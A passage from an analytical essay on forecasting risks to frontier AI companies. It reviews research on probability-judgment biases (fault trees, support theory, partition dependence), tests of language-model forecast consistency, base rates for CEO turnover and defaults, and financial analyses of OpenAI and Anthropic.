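| 16 mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The last column shows the answers of people who saw the full tree, with the missing branches dropped and the rest scaled up to 100%. The first group of students came close to these figures on every branch. The scaled figures are 43.2% for the battery and 31.6% for the fuel system, and the students gave 43.2% and 30.9%. Their answers made almost no allowance for faults in the starter or ignition, which their tree left out.

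The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" as lay people. On average, though, they did a little better than that suggests. Judging by the 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, those who saw the pruned tree should have moved 38 points to other problems, and they moved about 16. The students with the same pruned tree moved 6 points out of 39. The groups were small, but expertise seems to have reduced the problem without coming close to eliminating it.

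The experiment shows that people's answers depended on which tree they saw. It can't show which group was right about cars, because nobody compared the answers with repair records. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. In the same way, a short risk list can make a company look safer than a long one would, even to a reader who knows the list is incomplete.

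Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the amount of detail, using trees with between four and eight branches. Extra detail throughout the tree had little effect, but when they presented one branch as two, people judged it more important. An analyst who splits "hostile government action" into an export order and a competition case may therefore make governments look like a bigger threat without having learned anything new about them.

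Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect branches missing from a fault tree. The first, availability, is that people don't think of causes they can't see. The second, ambiguity, is that people may count a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by blaming the battery for a bad starter. The third, credibility, is that readers may trust whoever drew the tree to have included all the main causes. Russo and Kolzow varied how believable their cover story was, and separately recorded which causes people could come up with.

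Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the problem is availability, the list's maker needs better ways to search for entries. If it is ambiguity, the maker needs tighter resolution rules, and if it is misplaced trust, the maker needs to give an honest account of how the list was made. The 1978 results suggest that no single explanation is enough. The mechanics surely knew that cars have starters, so ignorance can't explain their answers, and the warning in the instructions should have reduced any belief that the tree was complete. Makers of risk lists use the warning and the extra branch more than any other remedies, but in this experiment most of the error remained despite them.

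### Why specific descriptions get higher probabilities

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description evokes a certain amount of supporting evidence, written *s*. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

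P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that a broad description of an event evokes less support than one that names the specific ways the event could happen (Brenner and Koehler, 1999, *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*). Replacing the broad description with the specific ones, which is called unpacking, can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make familiar ones more vivid.

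Suppose a company can end 2027 in only four ways: independent, owned by a large technology company, merged with a rival, or closed. A forecaster who considers each outcome separately gives the evidence for it 10 units. "The company does a deal" covers the second and third outcomes, but the forecaster might give this broad phrase only 14 units instead of 20. If the other two outcomes are considered separately and get 20 units, the judged probability of a deal is 14/34, or 41%. Unpacking the phrase into the two kinds of deal raises that to 20/40, or 50%. Unpacking the alternatives lowers the judged probability of a deal, because it adds to their units in the total.

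The same assumption explains why separate judgments can add up to more than 100%. Suppose four people each judge the probability of a different outcome. The person judging closure compares it with "anything else", a vague phrase that covers the other three outcomes. If the phrase evokes 18 units instead of 30, closure gets 10/28, or 35.7%, when it should get 25%. If the other three people make the same mistake about their own outcomes, the four answers add up to 143%. With only two possible outcomes, neither person has to lump alternatives together, so the answers should add up to 100%.

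In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested both predictions. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each about one of four outcomes, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
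| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

If the physicians discounted all the outcomes they weren't asked about by the same fraction, the formula implies that they gave those outcomes only about 41% of their proper weight. They probably hadn't forgotten them, because anyone who thinks about living ten years knows that people can also live for five. In this case, the physicians also gave each of the four specific outcomes a higher probability than its published frequency. Redelmeier and colleagues then gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half judged the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

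Another of their experiments is closer to a risk list with a residual entry. At Stanford, 59 junior doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", while the other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Each doctor's probabilities had to add up to 100%. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered exactly the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from doctors with the short list and 16% from those with the long one.

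The list can also change what people do. The researchers described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 students. When they mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. The number of dangers someone names could similarly sway a firm deciding whether to pay for a second AI supplier.

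One objection is that people may take the question as a hint, as when a patient assumes a doctor has a reason for asking about ectopic pregnancy. Tversky and Koehler tried to rule this out by making the choice of question visibly random. Each participant's own telephone number decided the question: someone whose number ended in 3 judged what share of couples have three children. The answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they also had less reason to take their question as a hint. Hints may matter more in a published risk list, because its maker chooses the entries for a reason and readers can sensibly take an event's inclusion as weak evidence that it is plausible.

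The excess may also grow as evidence accumulates. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged the probability that each was guilty. When the case file contained stronger evidence against all five, the probabilities added up to an even larger total. They attribute this to people taking less care to think through the alternatives one by one when they face a strong possibility. If several technology companies were reported to be preparing bids for the same AI company, separate estimates of each bidder's chance of buying it could easily add up to more than 100%, even though only one can buy it.

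In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory by distinguishing two steps in unpacking. Naming the parts within one description can raise the support for it, and judging each part separately can raise the total again:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one of their problems, people gave a lower probability to "homicide" than to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", though every homicide is one or the other. On a company's list, an analyst could write "a government restricts sales", write "the US or a foreign government restricts sales", or put the US and foreign governments in separate rows. The theory predicts that the total probability people give to a restriction will tend to rise from the first version to the third.

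These effects make the probabilities for specific entries on a risk list too high, because people compare them with a vague "nothing like this happens", and make those for broad entries and the residual too low. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. In their Stanford experiment, unpacking lowered the probabilities given to the named diagnoses, but the experiment did not show that the new figures were more accurate.

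Tversky and Koehler found that asking how often something happens in a group of cases, instead of how likely it is in a single case, was another partial remedy. It made the excess over 100% smaller. This supports asking how many of 100 similar companies would lose their chief executive in a year. But the fault tree instructions also asked about 100 cases, and the students still overlooked the missing branches. Asking for frequencies seems to help people judge the events on a list, but to do much less to remind them of events the list leaves out.

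### Examples that lower a probability

Unpacking an event doesn't always raise its judged probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 British and American students short descriptions of people and asked for probabilities. One description was of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged the same event, but with the pets described as "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

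The plain version averaged 56.2% across the items. Adding a typical example, like the tarantulas, barely changed the average (57.3%), but adding an atypical one, like the horses, lowered it to 44.6%. The same team had found a similar effect in an earlier experiment on causes of death, in which students gave "a natural cause" a higher probability than "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

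Support theory in its original form doesn't allow this, because naming an example should never reduce support. The team proposes that people who hear a broad category think of its typical members, so naming a typical example adds little. Naming an untypical one brings a weak case into the judgment, and people may average its support with the rest instead of adding it. Merely remembering the example isn't enough to produce the effect, since other students who memorised words such as "horses" before judging the plain version gave an average of 55%.

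Hadjichristidis and colleagues also question how reliable the original effect is. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted three times that naming the parts of a single description would raise the probability people gave it, and found this twice. In one of those two cases, people judged the chance that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The unpacked version mentioned a hung jury, which people given the plain version might well have forgotten. Rottenstreich later joined the critics. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues compared judgments such as whether a businessman deals with "a European country" or with "England, France, or some other European country". Typical examples again made no difference, and untypical ones lowered the probability people gave.

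The physicians and the students did different tasks, which may explain part of the conflict. The Stanford physicians gave each diagnosis its own number, while the students judging Sarah gave one number to a whole phrase, so a weak example could lower the number for the whole phrase. In a risk list, it seems safer to give a possibility its own row than to mention it as an example in a broader one.

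This effect matters most for the residual entry, because the likely surprises usually have their own rows already. The examples left to illustrate it are odd ones, so an entry that reads "something else, such as a meteorite hitting a data centre" may get a lower probability than plain "something else". The experiments didn't test a way to undo the effect, but leaving out the example avoids it.

### The pull towards equal shares

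In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described an effect they called partition dependence. When people divide 100% among a set of categories, their answers lean towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen suggested that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

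A simple version of the idea treats each answer as a weighted average, where *n* is the number of categories and *λ* is the strength of the pull:

judged probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × the probability the person would give without the pull

Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that a company will be sold in 2027, and the pull toward equal shares has a strength of 0.3. If "sold" is one of four outcomes on a list, their answer will be 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10%, or 14.5%. If the list's maker then replaces "sold" with three rows for three kinds of buyer, those rows make up half of the new six-row list. Their total becomes 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%, even though the person's information about a sale hasn't changed.

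The results from Stanford fit this account surprisingly well. An equal share is 33% on a list with three categories and 17% on a list with six, and the doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% and 16%. The match may be partly luck, since "none of the above" got far more than an equal share on the short list. The students who saw the full fault tree also gave far from equal shares, with averages from 5% for mischief to 26% for the battery. Vivid reminders and a pull towards equal shares would produce many of the same results, and both may contribute.

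Splitting a danger into many rows raises its judged probability, while merging many dangers into one row lowers their combined probability. A residual entry is always a single row, however many things it covers, so its probability will tend to be too low on a long list of exclusive outcomes. Where entries can overlap, people judge each one separately as yes or no, which makes two categories. If the same pull applies there, it would draw judgments towards 50% and make rare events look much too likely. With a pull of strength 0.3, someone who believed a funding shortfall had a 5% chance would say 18.5%.

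In Fox and Clemen's studies, only knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, and an analyst making a list can't always add more of it. The analyst can, however, check how much the layout matters by dividing the outcomes in two different ways, giving each version to different people, and comparing the totals. If one group gives "sold" 14% and the other gives it 22%, the analyst can report that range.

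### Training forecasters

All these remedies change the list or the question. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the US intelligence forecasting tournaments, tried training the forecasters instead. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised comparison of two short courses, one on imagining possible futures and the other on estimating probabilities.

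Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and to avoid giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look for reference classes, average estimates when they had several, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Each course took about 45 minutes at the start of the forecasting year, and a third group got no training.

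In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to nine groups. Within each kind of training, some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. They forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year, and 85 questions counted towards their Brier scores. The tournament's version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), twice the range of the usual one.

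The table averages the scores across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Both courses improved accuracy overall, but probability training improved it significantly more than scenario training did. Scenario training reduced the average score by about 9% in the first week but only 1% or 2% later, while probability training reduced it by 11% to 14% throughout. Imagining more futures may be most useful before forecasters can learn much about the answer from the news, though the study wasn't designed to test that explanation.

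Trained forecasters were also less overconfident. In the second year the team dropped the scenario course and compared probability training with no training. The trained group was again more accurate. Some people in the untrained group had taken the scenario course, which would have made the benefit harder to detect.

The result supports spending time on base rates when making a company risk list, even if that leaves less time for inventing scenarios. But the organisers wrote all the questions, so the experiment could not measure the main benefit of a course that helps people think of unlisted dangers.

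Relying on base rates can fail, as it did on a question about whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as months passed without such a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15% and worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Events forecast at 15% should happen about one time in seven, so this one result doesn't show that the training was a mistake.

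### Language models as forecasters

People can now ask a language model to fill in the probabilities on a risk list, and researchers have recently tested models for the same kinds of inconsistency. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's returns on company shares, usually putting each question in a separate session. They measured inconsistency by the size of the Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's stated odds that makes money whatever happens.

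All the models were inconsistent. An opponent could have made a guaranteed profit of 0.2% of the money staked against the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although the differences in accuracy were much smaller.

The errors don't all go the way support theory predicts for people. In one example from the study, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall in a share's price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The parts add up to 78.33%, less than the whole. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a forecasting system that checks that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes don't add up to more than 100%. A check like that would catch the Tel Aviv physicians' error but not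 this one, because the total here is below 100%.

The consistency of the model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. Telling the model which company it was forecasting made its answers slightly less consistent, and adding a news headline made them much less so. Irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. Consistency improved when Andrews and Sarkar told the model how often the share's past returns had fallen in each range, but got much worse when they told it to count the frequencies itself and then apply judgment. Someone using a model for a company risk list should probably work out the base rates first and put them in the prompt.

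Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several remedies. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, a model released in November 2025, with access to news search. For each question they generated its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and a series of narrower and broader versions. GPT-5.1 answered each separately, and its answers were often inconsistent. The squared error was nearly five times as large for the sets of alternatives as for the pairs of opposites. Some of that difference is expected, because a longer list has more places for random errors.

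| Remedy | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency across alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask ten times and average | −6.6% | −42% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | −9.3% | −86% |

Making the forecasts consistent was easy but did little by itself to improve accuracy. The untrained model's revised forecasts added up perfectly but were less accurate than the ones it started with. The best method was to read the reasons for all the related forecasts together before changing any. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasons and showed the trained model only the questions and numbers, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. If a list gives a 20% chance of a sale and an 85% chance of staying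 independent, this result suggests rechecking the evidence for each figure before scaling both down to total 100%.

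## Historical frequencies and financial models

Base rates have already been calculated for a few entries on the list. Search firms can count new chief executives every year, and rating agencies can count missed debt payments, because both are public. The forecaster still has to decide how closely a frontier AI company resembles the companies in the count.

### Chief executive turnover

Several organisations count changes of chief executive, and their figures put the annual rate between 10% and 13%. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) puts the 2025 rate at 13% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies, projecting from announcements up to October. In 2024 it was 10%. The rate for the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller US companies, was 11%. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* counts 411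 changes among more than 3,600 companies worldwide, or 11%. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counts 168 new chief executives at 1,500 US companies, also 11%. Russell Reynolds' *Global CEO Turnover Index* records 30 changes in the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, which is 6% in six months, or 11.6% over a year at the same pace.

The investor in the earlier example gave a change of chief executive a probability of 8%, and would need a reason to go below 11%. One reason is that these counts cover companies listed on stock markets, and some of the changes are successions their boards had planned. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are in their early forties, so they are unlikely to retire soon. Anthropic's founders also hold a special class of shares, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects them to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely". That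 makes dismissal unlikely, but Anthropic's chief executive could still fall ill or resign. A reason to go higher is that nearly 40% of the US chief executives who left in 2025 had held the job for less than five years, according to Spencer Stuart, so many leave long before retirement.

The definitions also differ. The Conference Board counts announcements, so a handover announced in December 2027 for the following March counts toward 2027. Under the investor's rule it wouldn't count, because the successor would not yet hold the post at the end of the year. Such cases roughly cancel out across 500 companies, but for a single company one of them can determine whether the entry comes true.

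The choice of reference class can matter more than any of this. OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025) breaks down the S&P 500 by total shareholder return, which is the change in the share price plus dividends. The last two columns of the table use the investor's estimate that a change of chief executive would destroy 20% of the company's value.

| Reference class | Rate in 2024 | Rate in 2025 | Expected loss, 2024 rate | Expected loss, 2025 rate |
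|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three quarters by shareholder return | 7% | 12% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Bottom quarter | 18% | 14% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

With the 2024 data, the two classes differ by 11 percentage points. At 7%, the entry stays fourth on the investor's list by expected loss, and at 18% it rises to second, just above a funding shortfall. With the 2025 data, the gap is two points and the entry ranks third at either rate. The bottom quarter contains only about 125 companies, so its fall from 18% to 14% means five fewer chief executives left, which could easily be chance. The rise among the better performers, from about 26 departures to 45, is probably not due to chance.

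It's also unclear which row OpenAI belongs in. It has no traded shares, so it has no shareholder return. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), and at $1.25 trillion in the funding round it was completing in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By valuation it is a strong performer, but by December its revenue had fallen well short of the company's forecast, which would put it in the other row. A forecaster who can't choose between the rows should report a range of about 7% to 18%. The investor's 8% is near the bottom of that range.

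### Default rates

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Ratings of BB+ and below are called speculative grade, and the CCC and C categories are close to the bottom. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) counts 145 corporate defaults worldwide in 2024, down from 153 in 2023, and S&P Global reports that the number fell by a further 19% in 2025. These counts cover the industrial companies, utilities, banks and insurers that S&P rates.

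Credit ratings distinguish well between companies that are likely to default and those that are not. Of the 130 defaulters that had a rating at the start of 2024, S&P Global Ratings had 97 in the CCC and C categories, and all but one were speculative grade. A forecaster who uses the average default rate for all rated companies therefore mixes a large group that almost never defaults with a small one that often does.

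S&P expected 4% of speculative-grade US companies to default in the year to September 2026, according to Daily FT's *Global credit conditions set to remain resilient in 2026 despite sectoral divergences*. That is close to the investor's 5% chance of a funding shortfall, but the two figures measure different events. The investor's rule requires a missed debt payment or a funding round at under half the last valuation. Nearly 60% of the 2024 defaults were distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept new terms worth less than the original promise. If the same share applied to the US companies, and no exchange involved a missed payment, only about 1.6% of the companies would miss a debt payment. Default studies don't cover funding rounds at reduced valuations, because selling shares cheaply isn't a default.

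A frontier AI company also owes money in an unusual form. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by its November filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's pace. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026) puts the part due within 12 months at $70 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The probability of a default in 2027 therefore seems much lower than 4%. Over ten years, the record of ordinary speculative-grade borrowers is of very little use, since hardly any of them have promised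 to spend 13 years' revenue.

### Highly valued start-ups

Failure and acquisition rates for highly valued start-ups seem more relevant, because OpenAI and Anthropic both grew up as start-ups. This class usually includes any start-up valued at $1 billion or more, but OpenAI's latest valuation is 1,250 times that threshold, so both rates are different for OpenAI. Dozens of companies could buy a start-up worth $1 billion, but only a handful could pay for OpenAI, and competition authorities would closely examine a bid from most of them. OpenAI also raised $122 billion in the round that closed in March, so it can survive losses that would bankrupt any ordinary start-up in the class.

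The outcome is also hard to define. "Acquired" covers both a sale that makes the founders rich and a rescue at a fraction of the last valuation, so a forecaster who wants this rate should count the two separately. The forecaster should also choose the companies in the reference class by their valuation at a fixed past date, because a list of start-ups that are highly valued today omits most of those that have failed.

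### HSBC's model of OpenAI

In a financial model, an analyst projects a company's revenue and costs year by year but does not forecast dated events. In November 2025, the bank HSBC updated its model of OpenAI and projected that the company would have more than $213 billion in revenue in 2030 but still be unprofitable, and would need another $207 billion by then to pay for its plans. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the model, and Techzine gives more of its assumptions.

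HSBC started from user numbers, assuming that OpenAI would grow from about 800 million users to 3 billion by 2030, or 44% of the world's adults outside China, and that the share of users who pay would rise from 5% to 10%. It also assumed that companies selling language models would capture some of the digital advertising market. These assumptions gave a consumer market of $129 billion in 2030 and a business market of $386 billion. OpenAI's share of the consumer market would fall from about 71% to 56%, and its share of the business market from about 50% to 37%. Its revenue would then be $72 billion plus $143 billion, or $215 billion, close to the published total. If OpenAI kept its 2025 shares of the same two markets, it would earn about $285 billion. So about $70 billion a year depends on how fast rivals catch up, which is a gradual process that doesn't happen on a particular date.

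HSBC expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud computing and other AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030. How HSBC got from that figure to the $207 billion gap is less clear than reports suggest. Techzine sets $282 billion of free cash flow (the money left after all costs) and $67.5 billion from other sources against the $792 billion, but that would leave a gap of $442.5 billion. Lichtenberg reports that HSBC expected cumulative free cash flow to be negative. If the $282 billion is a deficit, the other sources reduce it to $214.5 billion, which is close to the published gap, so this is probably what HSBC meant. The two readings differ by more than $500 billion in how much cash the business itself would generate, although the published gap is the same.

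The gap was very sensitive to the share of users who pay. If 20% of users paid instead of 10%, OpenAI would take in another $194 billion by 2030, almost enough to close the gap. Every 500 million extra users would add only about $36 billion, so closing the gap through user growth alone would take about 2.9 billion more people, nearly doubling the 3 billion already in the model. New contracts also affected the estimate. HSBC revised its model to include a $250 billion deal with Microsoft and a $38 billion deal with Amazon, neither of which brought in new capital.

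A year later, most of HSBC's assumptions look cautious. In November 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company had more than 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. At least 8% of users were therefore paying, compared with the 6% expected from a steady rise from 5% in 2025 to HSBC's 10% in 2030. The number of users grew by 50% in a year, while growth of about 30% a year would be enough to reach HSBC's 3 billion by 2030.

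OpenAI closed its $122 billion round about four months after HSBC published its estimate of a $207 billion gap. The round equals 59% of that gap, but the true share could be lower because some of the money may overlap with the Nvidia investment that HSBC had already counted. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, and cites a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion round. By November it had completed an initial $11 billion of its new funding. Subtracting these sums from $207 billion would not give the new gap, because costs have changed since HSBC built its model.

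Revenue is harder to judge. OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. At the end of November its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion. From there, it needs to grow by about 50% a year to earn $213 billion in 2030. That is far slower than its recent growth, but annualised revenue had not changed for two months. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) puts it almost a fifth below the company's forecast for the last quarter of the year. If revenue stayed flat for a full year, it would then need to grow by about 75% a year.

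The usual explanation for the stall is the weak reception of one model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) makes the same connection. A risk list could have included "the next model disappoints customers", but that item would have needed a resolution rule. A rule based on benchmark scores might well have missed the disappointment, which showed up in customers' spending.

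### What suppliers' debts reveal

Because OpenAI has no traded shares, investors often look at companies that depend on it. One measure of the risk that such a company will default is the price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays its holder if a borrower defaults. Dividing the swap's yearly price by the share of the debt that lenders would expect to lose in a default gives a rough yearly probability of default. If a swap cost 1.5% of the sum insured per year and lenders expected to lose 60%, the probability would be 2.5%. The real probability is usually lower, because sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk.

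Lichtenberg reports that HSBC noted a "sharp increase" in the price of Oracle's swaps in November 2025. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, so part of the rise probably reflected doubts about whether OpenAI could pay. But Oracle had also just borrowed heavily, and the swap price doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Share prices have the same problem. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the news of OpenAI's missed target in December 2026 set off a fall in Asian technology shares, and OpenAI is a major customer of both Nvidia and Oracle. The fall is good evidence that trouble at OpenAI spreads to its suppliers, and is therefore a common cause of risks on any list written for them. It is much weaker evidence of how likely that trouble is.

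### Growth that appears on no list of shocks

Anthropic's revenue illustrates how much a company can change between the events on a list. The table combines quarterly figures from Rijo and from SentiSense's *Anthropic Reports $11.5B Revenue in Second Quarter*. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting sales in the first nine months from the year's total of about $4.6 billion.

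| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.05 billion | about 49% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

An early report put the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz called "not good growth". A week later, Anthropic's updated filing gave a slightly higher figure. The filing also lists the company's risks at length.

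In December 2025 Dario Amodei told Fortune that perhaps the most likely outcome was that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, and Fortune (2026) later called the remark prophetic. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was reporting revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, although the two companies have calculated revenue differently. That reversal, which happened without a lawsuit, a dismissal or a crash, may be the most important change in the industry in 2026.

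The growth rate was very hard to forecast. Someone who expected in January 2026 that growth would continue at 49% a quarter would have predicted about $6.8 billion for the third quarter. The actual figure was two and a half times that. Someone who extrapolated from the second quarter's 144% growth would have predicted $28 billion, about two-thirds more than the actual figure.

The slowdown in the third quarter also had no single cause that could be an entry in a list of risks. Mowshowitz mentions that users disliked several of the company's models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that some people blame the season. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

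The table compares growth with shocks for a company that starts with revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The second column gives its quarterly revenue after eight quarters of steady growth. The other two reduce that figure by the losses the investor expected from hostile government action (15%) and from a funding shortfall (70%). The investor estimated losses of value, so applying them to revenue is only an approximation.

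| Growth per quarter | No shock | A shock that removes 15% | A shock that removes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $36.4 billion | $31.0 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 20% | $73.1 billion | $62.1 billion | $21.9 billion |
| 30% | $138.7 billion | $117.9 billion | $41.6 billion |

A company that grows 30% a quarter and then suffers the worst shock on the list still ends up larger than one that grows 10% a quarter with no shock. For a company growing 20% a quarter, the 15% shock has the same effect over two years as growth slowing to 17.6%, a difference few outsiders would notice in a single quarter's results. The expected losses from all five entries on the investor's list add up to about 16% a year. Over two years, that is equivalent to quarterly growth slowing from 20% to 15%, a drop of five percentage points, whereas Anthropic's growth fell by 97 points between one quarter and the next.

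This comparison is a little unfair to risk lists, because some shocks reduce revenue by slowing growth. A company that loses its technical lead will probably win fewer customers in every later quarter, and a forecaster who lowers the growth rate for that reason shouldn't also subtract the 30% loss. Still, the list needs to be combined with a growth forecast. The investor could assign probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to quarterly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and then apply the shocks to each path. Average quarterly revenue before any shock would be $81.8 billion, but the outcomes would range from $36.4 billion to $138.7 billion, and that spread would account for most of the uncertainty.

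The list would also be more useful if it included events such as "Revenue in the last quarter of 2027 is below $40 billion," which has a date and a clear rule and counts low revenue whatever its cause.

### When the industry succeeds and the company doesn't

HSBC's analysts were optimistic about AI but still expected OpenAI to run short of money. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith makes a more general case for separating the prospects of AI from those of OpenAI. He worries that the technology could be enormously useful while the company goes under. Yahoo lost its early lead on the internet, and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia lost the smartphone race. Smith's concerns about OpenAI include high running costs, dependence on suppliers, and products that customers can easily replace with a rival's.

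When Smith raised these points with current and former OpenAI staff, they said none of it mattered because OpenAI would be the first to build artificial general intelligence, AI at or beyond human level. Smith compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. An enormous payoff belongs on the list as a possible good surprise, but the staff's answer holds only if a one-day lead would be decisive, and Smith sees little reason to expect that. HSBC left the possibility of such a payoff out of its model.

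The historical examples show that early leaders can lose, but not how often, because Smith picked companies that lost. A base rate would also need to include the early leaders that stayed ahead. The examples do show that a probability that AI will prosper can't simply be used for OpenAI. The company's revenue is the size of the market times its share, so if the market quadruples while its share falls to a quarter of its earlier level, its revenue stays the same.

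But some people argue that OpenAI's partners have too much at stake to let it fail. Microsoft and Amazon sell it computing power and have invested in it, and Nvidia profits from the chips its suppliers buy. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* quotes the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, who fears that in a crisis "this whole interlocking structure just freezes solid." Daleep Singh of the investment manager PGIM describes one way a crisis could spread. If OpenAI stumbled, rivals would lose their fear of missing out and buy fewer chips. Chips are collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so lenders' collateral would be worth less than they thought.

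Partners who expect that kind of damage have a strong motive to help, and they can do it cheaply by renegotiating. HSBC thought the larger partners might let OpenAI give up some data centre contracts, since less capacity is better than running out of cash. But Singh doubts the US government would step in, and Sam Altman has rejected the idea, writing that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail".

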